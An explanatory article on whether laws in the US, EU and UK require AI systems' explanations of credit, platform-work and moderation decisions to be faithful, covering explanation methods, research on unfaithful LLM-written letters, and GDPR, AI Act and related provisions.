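# Legal duties of accuracy for explanations that AI products give about their own decisions

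## What it means for an AI explanation to be accurate

An explanation of an automated decision tells a person why a system produced a particular result, such as refusing a loan, ranking one offer above another, removing a post or giving a certain answer to a question. Some laws require companies to give these explanations. Many companies also give them voluntarily, because customers like to know why and because products built on language models (AI systems that generate text) can easily produce a reason for anything. Whether a company must give an explanation is a separate question from whether the explanation must be true. Credit law, data protection law, the European Union's AI Act and consumer law each answer part of the second question.

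A lending app turns down an applicant. Four things in her file count against her: a short credit history, high use of her existing credit, a late payment, and several recent inquiries from other lenders. The app sends her a message with two reasons, the late payment and the inquiries.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives numbers for a file like this one. Compared with an applicant whom the lender would approve, the late payment independently adds 3 points to her risk score and the inquiries add 2.5. (The points are log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that she defaults.) The short history and the high credit use add 4 points, but only when they occur together. A standard method of dividing responsibility assigns 2 of those points to each factor, so a message with room for two reasons lists the late payment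 and the inquiries. Yet paying down her cards would remove all 4 points. If the app approves anyone below 6 points, that would take her from 9.5 to 5.5 and get her the loan, while clearing the late payment alone would leave her at 6.5 and clearing the inquiries alone would leave her at 7. Both reasons in the message are real, but it omits the high credit use, which would be more useful for her to fix than either of them.

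### Three things called accuracy

Whether that message is accurate depends on which of three things the word refers to. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, separates two of them in guidance, the ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). One is the accuracy of personal data, which must not be "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". If a bank has reported the applicant's card balance at ten times its real size, her data fail this test. The other is what the ICO calls statistical accuracy, meaning how often a system gets the right answer. Here the question is whether she would in fact have defaulted. A system can be lawful and still guess wrong about some people, though the regulator wants organisations to record such outputs as guesses and not as facts. (The guidance has been under review since a new data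 law came into force in June 2025.)

An explanation is accurate, in the sense used here, if it correctly describes how the system reached its decision. This is separate from whether the system's data and prediction are correct. Suppose a lender's records overstate an applicant's card balance, and that balance goes into her score. A message that listed high credit use would be wrong about her finances but right about the decision, and she would need that message to discover the error. A lender can also be correct that she would default and still give her an invented reason. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) points out that when a model discriminates against a group, an explanation that correctly shows the discrimination is accurate. Such an explanation does not justify the decision and may be the best evidence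 against it.

### Faithful and plausible

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it correctly reports what produced the result, and plausible when it sounds convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg helped make this distinction standard in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), where they complained that many of their colleagues confused the two. Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation gives the real basis for the prediction.

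Reading an explanation carefully does not settle whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so human ratings can only measure plausibility. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation does not settle the question either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

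They also doubt that perfect faithfulness is possible. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it leaves something out, and a critic can nearly always find an input for which it doesn't match the process. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and in which cases. That seems right for engineering but is awkward for law, where someone has to decide whether a particular statement was false.

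A list of reasons can also be read in several ways. The applicant's message could mean that the late payment and the inquiries counted against her, which is true. It could mean that they were the two largest factors, which is true if one accepts splitting the joint effect equally. Or it could mean that she should fix these first, which is false. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation asserts, and they show that well-known formulas for measuring faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

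### Where explanations come from

The oldest kind of explanation is a notice that the company writes itself, often by choosing from a stock list of reasons. The notice can be false because someone lied. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a creditor could disclose an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic. A notice can also become false because the model changed. If the lender retrains its model and recent credit inquiries no longer count, a template that still lists them is wrong even though nobody edited it.

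A post hoc explanation is produced after a decision by a method separate from the one that made it. The most common type, feature attribution, gives each input a number for its share in the result. SHAP, the dominant method, averages an input's contribution across all possible combinations of the other inputs. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, applied both methods to one credit model. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs but agreed only weakly on the order, and the input that LIME ranked first came eleventh under SHAP. Neither ranking is necessarily wrong, because the methods measure somewhat different things. But a lender that could list only two reasons would give customers a different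 pair depending on which method it used.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result, such as a lower card balance. It is false if that change would not have led to an approval, and it can mislead if the software calculates it as though the applicant could change one input without affecting the others.

Few applicants can use a SHAP value of +0.135, so some systems have a language model turn the numbers into a letter. This adds a second source of error. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, gave three commercial models a ranked list of factors and asked them to repeat it. In 3,000 runs the models made one mistake, writing "Past 2 Months" where the list had "Past 2 Years". The researchers then withheld the ranking and asked the models to work out the top four factors from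 the applicant's data and the predicted risk. Without worked examples, the models matched between 6 and 23 percent of the scoring model's top four, on average. Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would match about 17 percent. Two worked examples raised the best result to 52 percent. Newer language models may know more about lending in general, but general knowledge does not show how a particular lender's model weighed a particular application.

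Copying a list is also easier than writing prose from it. Pratama and Tseng audited a letter that a very small language model wrote for an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000. The scoring model put the chance of default at 94 percent, mainly because of the size of the loan, which the letter omitted. It attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business purpose, all of which had lowered the estimate, even though the prompt had given the correct effect for two of them. Pratama and Tseng note that one letter from one small model gives no failure rate. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested five models of different sizes on refusals in credit, education and employment, and they too found plausible but false statements. Particular values in a person's file triggered the errors. Those values were more common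 in some social groups than in others, so some groups got less faithful letters, a gap that disappeared with a more faithful model.

An explanation can also be entirely true and still fail the person who relies on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested how 20 language models explained denials under seven sets of fixed rules, including US public housing rules. In one case, a family was ineligible both because its assets exceeded the limit and because it owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to bar the family, but the model mentioned only the assets. A family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again. Of nearly 18,000 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37 percent would have left the person facing another refusal after fixing everything the explanation mentioned. The strongest models did far better, giving a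 workable set of reasons in 92 to 99 percent of the denials that had several causes.

In these studies, the decision came from a scoring model or a rulebook, and the researchers could check the letter against it. There is no such record for a self-explanation, which is a language model's account of its own output. Suppose the lending app replaced its scoring model with a language model that read the file and refused the loan. If asked why, the language model would write a reason by the same process that produced the refusal. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that this process has no access to information about itself, so the result is unlikely to be genuine introspection. It adds that asking for an explanation can alter the decision. Some products also display reasoning text, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. This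 text looks like a record of how the answer came about because it comes first, but *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) cites experiments in which it did not always drive the answer.

### How a false explanation arises without a liar

An invented reason is sometimes a lie, but most of the cases above can be explained without any intent to deceive. A system that learns to explain from examples of human explanations learns what explanations look like. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that such training rewards plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) extends the point to current language models, arguing that their training overemphasises plausibility. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that these models tend to agree with their users, which makes an explanation more likely to match what the reader already believed.

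Pratama and Tseng attribute the errors in their letter to common beliefs about credit that the language model had absorbed, such as that venture lending is speculative, which overrode the figures in the prompt. This plausibly explains what the letter said about the business purpose, but not its claim that a high income raised the risk, since people commonly believe that a high income lowers it. Some of the error may simply have come from the limited ability of a small model.

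Whatever the cause of an inaccurate explanation, ordinary business checks don't catch it. The letter reads well, the employee who approves the template finds it sensible, and the applicant has no access to the model. Because everyone involved can be sincere, a law that punishes only deliberate deception would miss much of the problem, but punishing every false statement would reach companies that had no idea their explanations were wrong. Pratama and Tseng weaken the excuse of ignorance somewhat, at least where a letter rests on attributions. Three automatic checks would have blocked theirs: that every factor in the letter was on the list supplied, that its direction matched, and that the largest factor appeared.

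### What the law could require

The lending app raises three legal questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

In the United States, a creditor that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems, a category that includes credit scoring.

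Not every law that requires an explanation expressly requires it to be accurate. In the US, the official interpretation of Regulation B, which covers credit decisions, requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues read this as requiring explanations to be faithful to the model. The EU AI Act's phrase "clear and meaningful" does not mention accuracy, and whether it implies accuracy is a matter of interpretation.

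An explanation may count as a misleading statement even if the company had no duty to give it. Suppose no law requires a credit app to give reasons, but it offers a "Why was I refused?" button as a convenience. Liability under consumer law generally depends on whether a statement is material, meaning likely to affect what a consumer decides or does. An applicant who presses the button and then waits six months for old inquiries to drop off her file, when she could have paid down a card, has plainly acted on the explanation. It is still unclear whether the explanation counts as a claim about how the system works or only as a friendly summary.

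### Who answers for the explanation

Several companies may help produce one message. Suppose a software firm develops the scoring model and sells it under its own brand, a lender runs it inside the app, and a third company supplies the language model that writes the letters. *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of AI Act definitions, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The software firm and the language model's supplier are both providers. The lender is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in its work. If it had also built the scoring model and put it into service under its own name, it would be both a provider and a deployer.

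Data protection law divides the roles differently. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), places its main duties on the controller, which is whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. The lender is the controller because it decides to collect and score the applicant's file. The software firm might also become a controller if it used the file for its own purposes, such as improving its product.

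The AI Act splits the work of explaining between providers and deployers. According to Sovrano and colleagues, the provider of a high-risk system must document its logic and tell deployers how to interpret its outputs, while the deployer must explain the individual decision to the person affected. The applicant's claim is therefore against the lender, which may know the model only through the software firm's manual. Not all of these duties are in force. The Act, amended in 2026, applies only in part until it takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. American credit law does not use these categories and requires the creditor to give reasons, even when another company built the model.

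## The GDPR and newer European laws on credit, platform work and content moderation

No article of the GDPR expressly requires an explanation of an automated decision to be true. Someone who receives a false explanation has to rely on provisions written mainly for other purposes, such as the right to information about how a company uses personal data and the general duty to process data fairly. Newer EU laws add duties for some decisions about credit, platform work and content moderation, and some of their wording makes an invented reason easier to challenge.

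### Which decisions the GDPR covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that set out the law's aims, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The applicant the lending app turned down therefore has this right if nobody at the lender considered her file.

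Even a simple if-then rule can produce a decision in this sense if it evaluates something about the person, according to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary. A lock that only compares fingerprints does not make such a decision. The word "solely" is harder to apply, because a lender could have an employee click "approve" on every refusal. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 count this as human involvement only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can itself be the decision if a lender draws heavily on it.

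A company may still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

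Article 22 does not list an explanation among these safeguards, but the right to contest is hard to use without one. If the applicant proved that her late payment was the bank's mistake, the app would still refuse her because of her card use, which the message never mentioned. This is a good argument for reading the GDPR as requiring faithful explanations, but it relies on the purpose of the right to contest. The GDPR's wording on information is in other articles.

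### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

Three provisions require a company that makes decisions of this kind to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to explain the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for the person. They differ mainly in timing. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the company collects data directly from the person. Article 14(2)(g) applies when the data come from another source, such as a credit bureau, and normally gives the company up to a month. Article 15(1)(h) applies whenever the person asks, including after a refusal.

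The phrase refers to the logic that the company actually uses. A lender that describes a scorecard it abandoned last year has not given information about the logic involved in this year's decisions, however clear the description is. The phrase therefore requires a faithful account, but it doesn't specify how detailed the account must be. A lender could truthfully tell every applicant that it considers payment history, existing debts and recent inquiries without explaining to any of them why they were refused.

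The word "meaningful" in the GDPR does not explicitly require accuracy either. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU compared the regulation's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese words suggest that the information should be useful, the Romanian word that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish words that it should be important. The English and German words can mean either that people can understand the information or that it has some value. The Court treated these senses as complementary. It is still hard to see how a false account of the logic could be useful or relevant to someone who wants to contest a decision.

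Article 12(1) governs the form of the information, which must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language. A short, well-written, invented reason could meet all of these requirements except perhaps transparency, which may imply honesty. Requiring brevity can also make an explanation less faithful, because the company must leave things out. The 2018 guidelines are more helpful because they advise companies to find simple ways to tell people the rationale behind a decision or the criteria "relied on in reaching" it, meaning the criteria the system actually used.

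In the GDPR, only recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". A recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot create a right, and "such assessment" is ambiguous. The European Parliament's 2014 draft had similar words in an article that required human assessment, so the phrase originally referred to that. If it still does, the recital concerns the reasons of the employee who reviewed the case, not those of the software.

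### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2016 and 2017, before the GDPR applied, academics argued over whether these provisions together give people a right to have a particular decision explained. In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman told machine learning researchers that the new law would effectively create such a right, relying on the duty to give meaningful information about the logic involved. They suggested that an adequate explanation would at least show how inputs relate to predictions, so that a person could find out which inputs mattered most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend loans for minorities.

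In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that no binding words in the GDPR require a company to explain an individual decision after making it, as opposed to explaining how its system works in general. The legislators had considered putting an explanation of the decision into an article but left it in a recital, apparently on purpose. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company obtains data, usually before it has decided anything. Article 15 can apply later, but it repeats the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to the future. Wachter and her colleagues concluded that people had a limited right to be informed about the system.

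Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training. They argued that it also has to help that person use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They rejected the sharp line between explaining a system and explaining a decision, because someone who knows how a deterministic system works and what data went into it can work out why it produced a given result.

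The drafting history weakens any claim that rests on recital 71 alone. The argument about Article 15 is less convincing, since the same words can call for different information depending on when a person asks. Before a decision, "logic involved" naturally means the system's general logic, but afterwards it can also include how that logic was applied to the person. Selbst and Powles's point about deterministic systems works for a scorecard with a dozen rules, but few people could trace a decision through a large neural network even if they had all of it, and a language model may give different answers to the same file.

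In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" is the closest EU data protection law has come to explicitly requiring that explanations be faithful. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, still called the existence of a true right under the GDPR contested, and wrote that Articles 13 to 15 create no substantive right to a detailed explanation. The ruling makes the existence of the right hard to dispute, but how much detail an explanation must give is still open to argument.

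The Articles require this information "at least" for decisions under Article 22, so a lender whose staff properly review each refusal can argue that it owes no explanation.

### Whether the explanation is itself personal data

The principles in Article 5(1) apply to every use of personal data, including decisions in which employees take part. Article 5(1)(a) requires processing to be lawful, fair and transparent. In *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25* (2020), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, treated truthfulness as part of fairness and said that companies should not mislead people about how they process their data. A made-up reason for refusing a loan misleads the applicant in this way, whether the company had to give a reason or chose to. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they give regulators a fairly direct basis for acting against invented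 explanations.

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data about them corrected. These articles cover an explanation only if it is personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A general description of a lender's model falls outside this definition because it is not about the applicant. Suppose the lender tells a loan applicant, "We refused you because you paid late in March." The claim that she paid late is plainly personal data, but the claim that the lender refused her for this reason is harder to classify.

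In two rulings under the GDPR's predecessor, the Court of Justice reached different conclusions on whether written assessments are personal data. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal memos about their cases. The Court held that the facts about them were personal data but the legal analysis was not, partly because an applicant could not check the analysis for accuracy and have it rectified. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers in an accountancy exam were the candidate's personal data. One of its examples of how such data could be inaccurate was comments that did not correctly record the examiner's evaluation.

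That example is very close to an unfaithful explanation. *Nowak* also seems the better guide to a credit message, because a statement about which parts of an applicant's file lowered her score is about her, not about the meaning of a law, and someone with access to the model can check it. A lender would reply that the message describes its model's reasoning, as the Dutch memos described an official's reasoning. On balance the applicant has the stronger case, but neither ruling concerned an automated explanation.

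Even if she is right, the standard is not absolute. A company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data, in light of the purposes for which it uses the data. A refusal message is meant to tell applicants why they were refused, so a false reason defeats its purpose. Article 5(2) requires the controller, here the lender, to show that it complied, and a lender that never compares its letters with its model would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps. Fines for infringing these principles can reach €20 million or 4 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

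Correcting the explanation would not reverse the refusal, but it would give the applicant the real reasons, which she could use to contest the decision or repair her finances. She would first need some reason to suspect that the message was false. Correcting the data behind the decision is a separate matter. In its 2025 ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU based the right to check those data on the opening words of Article 15(1), which give access to the data themselves, and not on the provision on logic, so a careful applicant would request both the data and an explanation of the logic.

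### Credit, platform work and content moderation

The most specific EU law for a refused loan is now the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225). Under Article 18, a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The processing need not be solely automated, so an employee's review does not remove the right. The creditor must give her a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. She can also express her view and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision.

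"Clear and comprehensible" describes how the explanation should read. The requirement that it be faithful has to be inferred from the consumer's right to an explanation of the assessment, which an account of an imaginary assessment would not satisfy. That reading is sensible, but a court has to adopt it.

The Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, whether or not they are employees. Article 11 gives them a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports. The platform must also provide a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the "facts, circumstances and reasons" that led to the decision. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. A worker who asks for a review must get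 a precise and adequately substantiated written reply within two weeks. Dirutigliano and Baldini describe both this article and Article 86 of the AI Act as more explicit than the GDPR.

Under Article 11, the reasons that led to a decision are its causes. If a platform's fraud model blocked a courier because of an unusual GPS pattern, a letter attributing the block to customer complaints would be wrong, even if customers had complained and the complaints would have justified the block.

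The Digital Services Act uses similar language for online content. Article 17 requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they remove or demote a post, cut off payments or suspend an account because of illegal content or a breach of the service's terms. The statement must include the facts and circumstances the service relied on, the legal or contractual ground, and any use of automated means. It must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and allow the user to appeal effectively.

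Suppose a classifier removes a photo because of a logo in the background, and a language model then generates a notice telling the user that the caption insulted an ethnic group. The notice misstates the facts the platform relied on. If the platform instead correctly writes that software detected the photo and that it removed the photo under its rule on extremist symbols, it arguably satisfies Article 17 of the Digital Services Act without revealing that the logo triggered the removal. The platform must disclose whether and how it used automation, but this duty does not clearly extend to how the classifier weighed different parts of the photo.

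The Digital Services Act is a regulation, so it applies without national legislation, and it has covered hosting services generally since 17 February 2024. The Consumer Credit Directive and the Platform Work Directive have to be turned into national law. States had until 20 November 2025 to adopt rules under the Consumer Credit Directive and had to apply them from 20 November 2026. France adopted its rules by ordinance in September 2025. The deadline for the Platform Work Directive was 2 December 2026, so practice under it has barely begun, even in states that met the deadline. A person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a credit applicant or courier there may have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

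### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The current article gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions and then lists exceptions. The Commission's version would instead list the conditions under which companies may make those decisions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the change abandons a general ban and makes automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, makes a similar criticism.

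The conditions would stay largely the same, but the one about contracts would become easier to meet. At present, a lender that calls an automated refusal "necessary" for a contract may have to explain why an employee could not have made the decision. Under the proposal, the refusal could qualify as necessary even if a human could also have made the decision.

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have resisted part of the Commission's draft. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council compromise appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions in its recital on Article 22. It appears to keep the Commission's point about contracts. It also keeps the draft's statement that a company choosing between equally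 effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

A less prominent change could matter more for explanations. A refused applicant gets an explanation by making an access request under Article 15, and the Commission wanted to let companies reject requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might have used this to reject a request from an applicant who wanted its reasons in order to sue. The May compromise would require the company to demonstrate an abusive intention, but its examples of abuse still include requests intended to adversely affect a judicial procedure. A lender facing a lawsuit would probably cite that example.

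None of this is law yet, and the existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, against the votes of Germany, Austria and Estonia, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Talks can start once the European Parliament has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. A June draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). According to a background note from the Council of the EU (2026), national leaders had asked for agreement on all the pending omnibus packages before the end of 2026. This one will miss that date.

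### The United Kingdom

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since loosened it. On 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). A company can now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in most cases. The main restriction is on decisions that use sensitive data, which require explicit consent or must meet narrower conditions involving a contract or legal authority. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

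In return, Article 22C requires safeguards for all such decisions. The company must give people information about the decisions it makes about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. "Information about decisions" is vaguer than "the logic involved", and on its own it might require the company to say only that software made the decision. But Articles 13 to 15 of the UK GDPR still separately require meaningful information about the logic. British courts may consider the EU ruling on what that phrase means but do not have to follow it. Ministers can also add to the safeguards by regulation, so they could require a proper explanation without a new Act of Parliament.

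British law is more helpful on accuracy. The ICO's test, which comes from the statute itself, treats personal data as inaccurate if it is incorrect or misleading. If a refusal message counts as personal data, one that is true but incomplete, like the applicant's, could be misleading under this test.

The ICO's most detailed advice on the subject is *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), which it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The advice, which predates the new articles, recommends telling people the reasons for a decision in plain, non-technical language. It separates these reasons from information about who is responsible, what data the system used and how safe or fair the system is.

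## The right to explanation in the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a company or public body makes with the help of a high-risk AI system. The European Commission's original proposal did not include this right, and the European Parliament added it in 2023. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for Austria's social affairs ministry, describes it as the only right in the Act that people can enforce directly against the organisation using the system. Article 86 plainly covers explanations of individual decisions, while the GDPR's wording leaves open to dispute whether it does too. Like the GDPR, Article 86 does not expressly require the explanation to be true.

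### Who can ask, and about which decisions

A person can ask for an explanation when a deployer has made a decision about them "on the basis of the output from a high-risk AI system" (*Article 86*, in the unofficial online copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The system must appear in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) go through that list in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the same ministry. The list includes scoring people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, selecting job applicants, grading students, deciding on public benefits and prioritising emergency calls. Article 86 excludes one group on the list, the safety components of critical infrastructure. Content moderation is not in Annex III, so a user whose photo a platform removed has to rely on the Digital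 Services Act.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems with uses listed in Annex III if they do not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that Article 86 does not cover a system that qualifies for this exemption at the time its provider markets it. They argue that a deployer cannot claim the exemption later by saying it used a high-risk system only in a minor way. Otherwise, a lender could defeat most requests for an explanation by claiming that its staff hardly looked at the score.

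The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, in a way that "they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, so the person's own view counts. Commentators disagree about whether a purely financial loss is enough. Hospes and colleagues think it can be, depending on its type and size.

The case is harder when one company runs the AI and another makes the decision. For example, a phone company might buy a credit score from an agency and then refuse a customer. Hospes and colleagues would probably say the customer can demand an explanation from the agency, because the agency is the deployer and its score can count as a decision. But the agency can explain only the score, and may not know what else the phone company considered.

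### Decisions with a human in the loop

A lender can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions, by having a competent employee review each refusal. Article 86 of the AI Act closes much of this gap. According to Hospes and colleagues, it applies even when a human makes the whole decision, as long as the decision is based on the system's output. Their example is a public body whose software picks out people for officials to investigate for fraud.

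Commentators disagree about how much the output must influence the decision. Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, and some conclude that Article 86 excludes decisions that software only helped to prepare. Hospes and colleagues reply that a recital cannot narrow the article, so the output only has to be relevant and more than a minor consideration. Wendehorst and Dorffner's similar test covers any use that could by its nature substantially influence the result. They also note that the Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling had already extended Article 22 to many scores, which removed much of the need for a separate right.

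Human involvement makes it harder to give a faithful explanation. An employee of the lending app might read the applicant's file with her risk score of 9.5 beside it and refuse her, despite having the authority to approve her. Asked why, the employee might cite the late payment. The employee may sincerely believe this was the reason and yet would have approved the same file with a score of 5. People often give too much weight to a computer's recommendation, sometimes without noticing, which is called automation bias. An explanation that only repeated the employee's reason would leave out the effect of the score.

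### What the explanation must contain

Article 86 partly addresses this problem by requiring the deployer to explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" as well as the decision itself. Hospes and colleagues interpret this role as covering the stage at which the organisation used the system, its purpose in doing so, how much of the decision the system determined, and what discretion staff had to depart from its output. The deployer should also explain how staff used that discretion in the particular case. A lender can check most of these facts in its own records without analysing the model. If its employees had followed all of the last 10,000 recommendations, the statement "our staff make every final decision" would be misleading about the system's role.

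The other required element, "the main elements of the decision taken", is vaguer. Hospes and colleagues interpret it as the factors that led to the decision, the data behind them and how they contributed. Parliament's version required "the main parameters of the decision taken and the related input data", but the final text dropped the input data, which is some evidence against including it. Hospes and colleagues would still include it, because under recital 171 the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and few people could contest a decision without knowing what data it was based on.

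They also report a disagreement about whether deployers must identify the inputs that most influenced a decision. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker does not think deployers generally have to, but he accepts that they must when those inputs are among the main elements of the decision. That exception seems to cover nearly every scored loan application, since it is hard to see what else the main elements could be.

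The word "main" in Article 86 helps the lending app's applicant. Her short history and high card use together raised her risk score more than either reason given in her message, so she could argue that the message left out the largest element of the decision. The lender would reply that it split this joint effect equally between the two factors, so neither ranked in the top two. Article 86 does not settle which method is right, although recital 171 favours hers, because the omitted combination was the most useful thing for her to know about.

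Article 86 sets no deadline, format or price for the explanation. Hospes and colleagues recommend using the GDPR's rules, which normally require a free answer within a month.

### Whether "clear and meaningful" implies faithful

Article 86 requires the explanation to be "clear and meaningful" but does not require it to be correct. Article 13 requires a provider's instructions to deployers to contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information". A lender defending an inaccurate explanation could argue from this difference that the legislators left correctness out of Article 86 deliberately.

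This argument is weak. Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of "the decision taken", and an invented reason is not an element of that decision, however clearly the lender expresses it. Recital 171 also envisages that applicants will use the explanation to exercise their rights, which they could not do with an invented reason. The Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR's "meaningful information" as covering the procedure and principles actually applied. That ruling concerned a different law, but a court would need a good reason to interpret "meaningful" in Article 86 as allowing invented reasons.

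It is less clear how much a deployer may simplify the explanation. Hospes and colleagues do not think it has to be complete, and they warn that including too many parameters could make it incomprehensible. But every omission makes the explanation less faithful in some respect.

Sovrano and colleagues show this trade-off in existing technical methods. They divide faithfulness into three parts: whether an explanation includes only factors that influenced the output, whether it leaves out only irrelevant factors, and whether it covers the model's full rationale. They scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on each part and on other properties, such as stability. SHAP got 5, 5 and 3 on the three parts, while LIME got 2 on all of them. No method got 5 for covering the full rationale. DiCE, which generates counterfactual explanations, did well at including only factors that influenced the output but got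 1 for stability, so two people with nearly identical files might receive different advice.

These scores are expert judgements, not measurements, and they only rank the ten methods against each other. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT produce first estimates, which they revised after reading the literature. They warn that a high compliance score would not prove that an explanation is lawful. For example, SHAP has the top score for not omitting relevant factors, but it would produce the equal split of the joint effect used in the applicant's message, and that message omits a relevant factor.

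### What the deployer gets from the provider

Article 13 is supposed to give the lender what it needs from the software firm that built the scoring model. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output, and must supply instructions for use. "Where applicable", the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and include information that helps the deployer interpret that output.

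"Where applicable" is a significant qualification because a provider could argue that its system has no such ability. Parliament's draft expressly tied the right to explanation to Article 13, but the final text dropped the reference. Hospes and colleagues argue that the two remain connected in practice, since a deployer cannot explain a system it cannot interpret. Article 86 has no exception for a deployer whose supplier misled it. If the software firm's reason codes are wrong, the lender has given its applicant a false explanation and must take the matter up with the firm.

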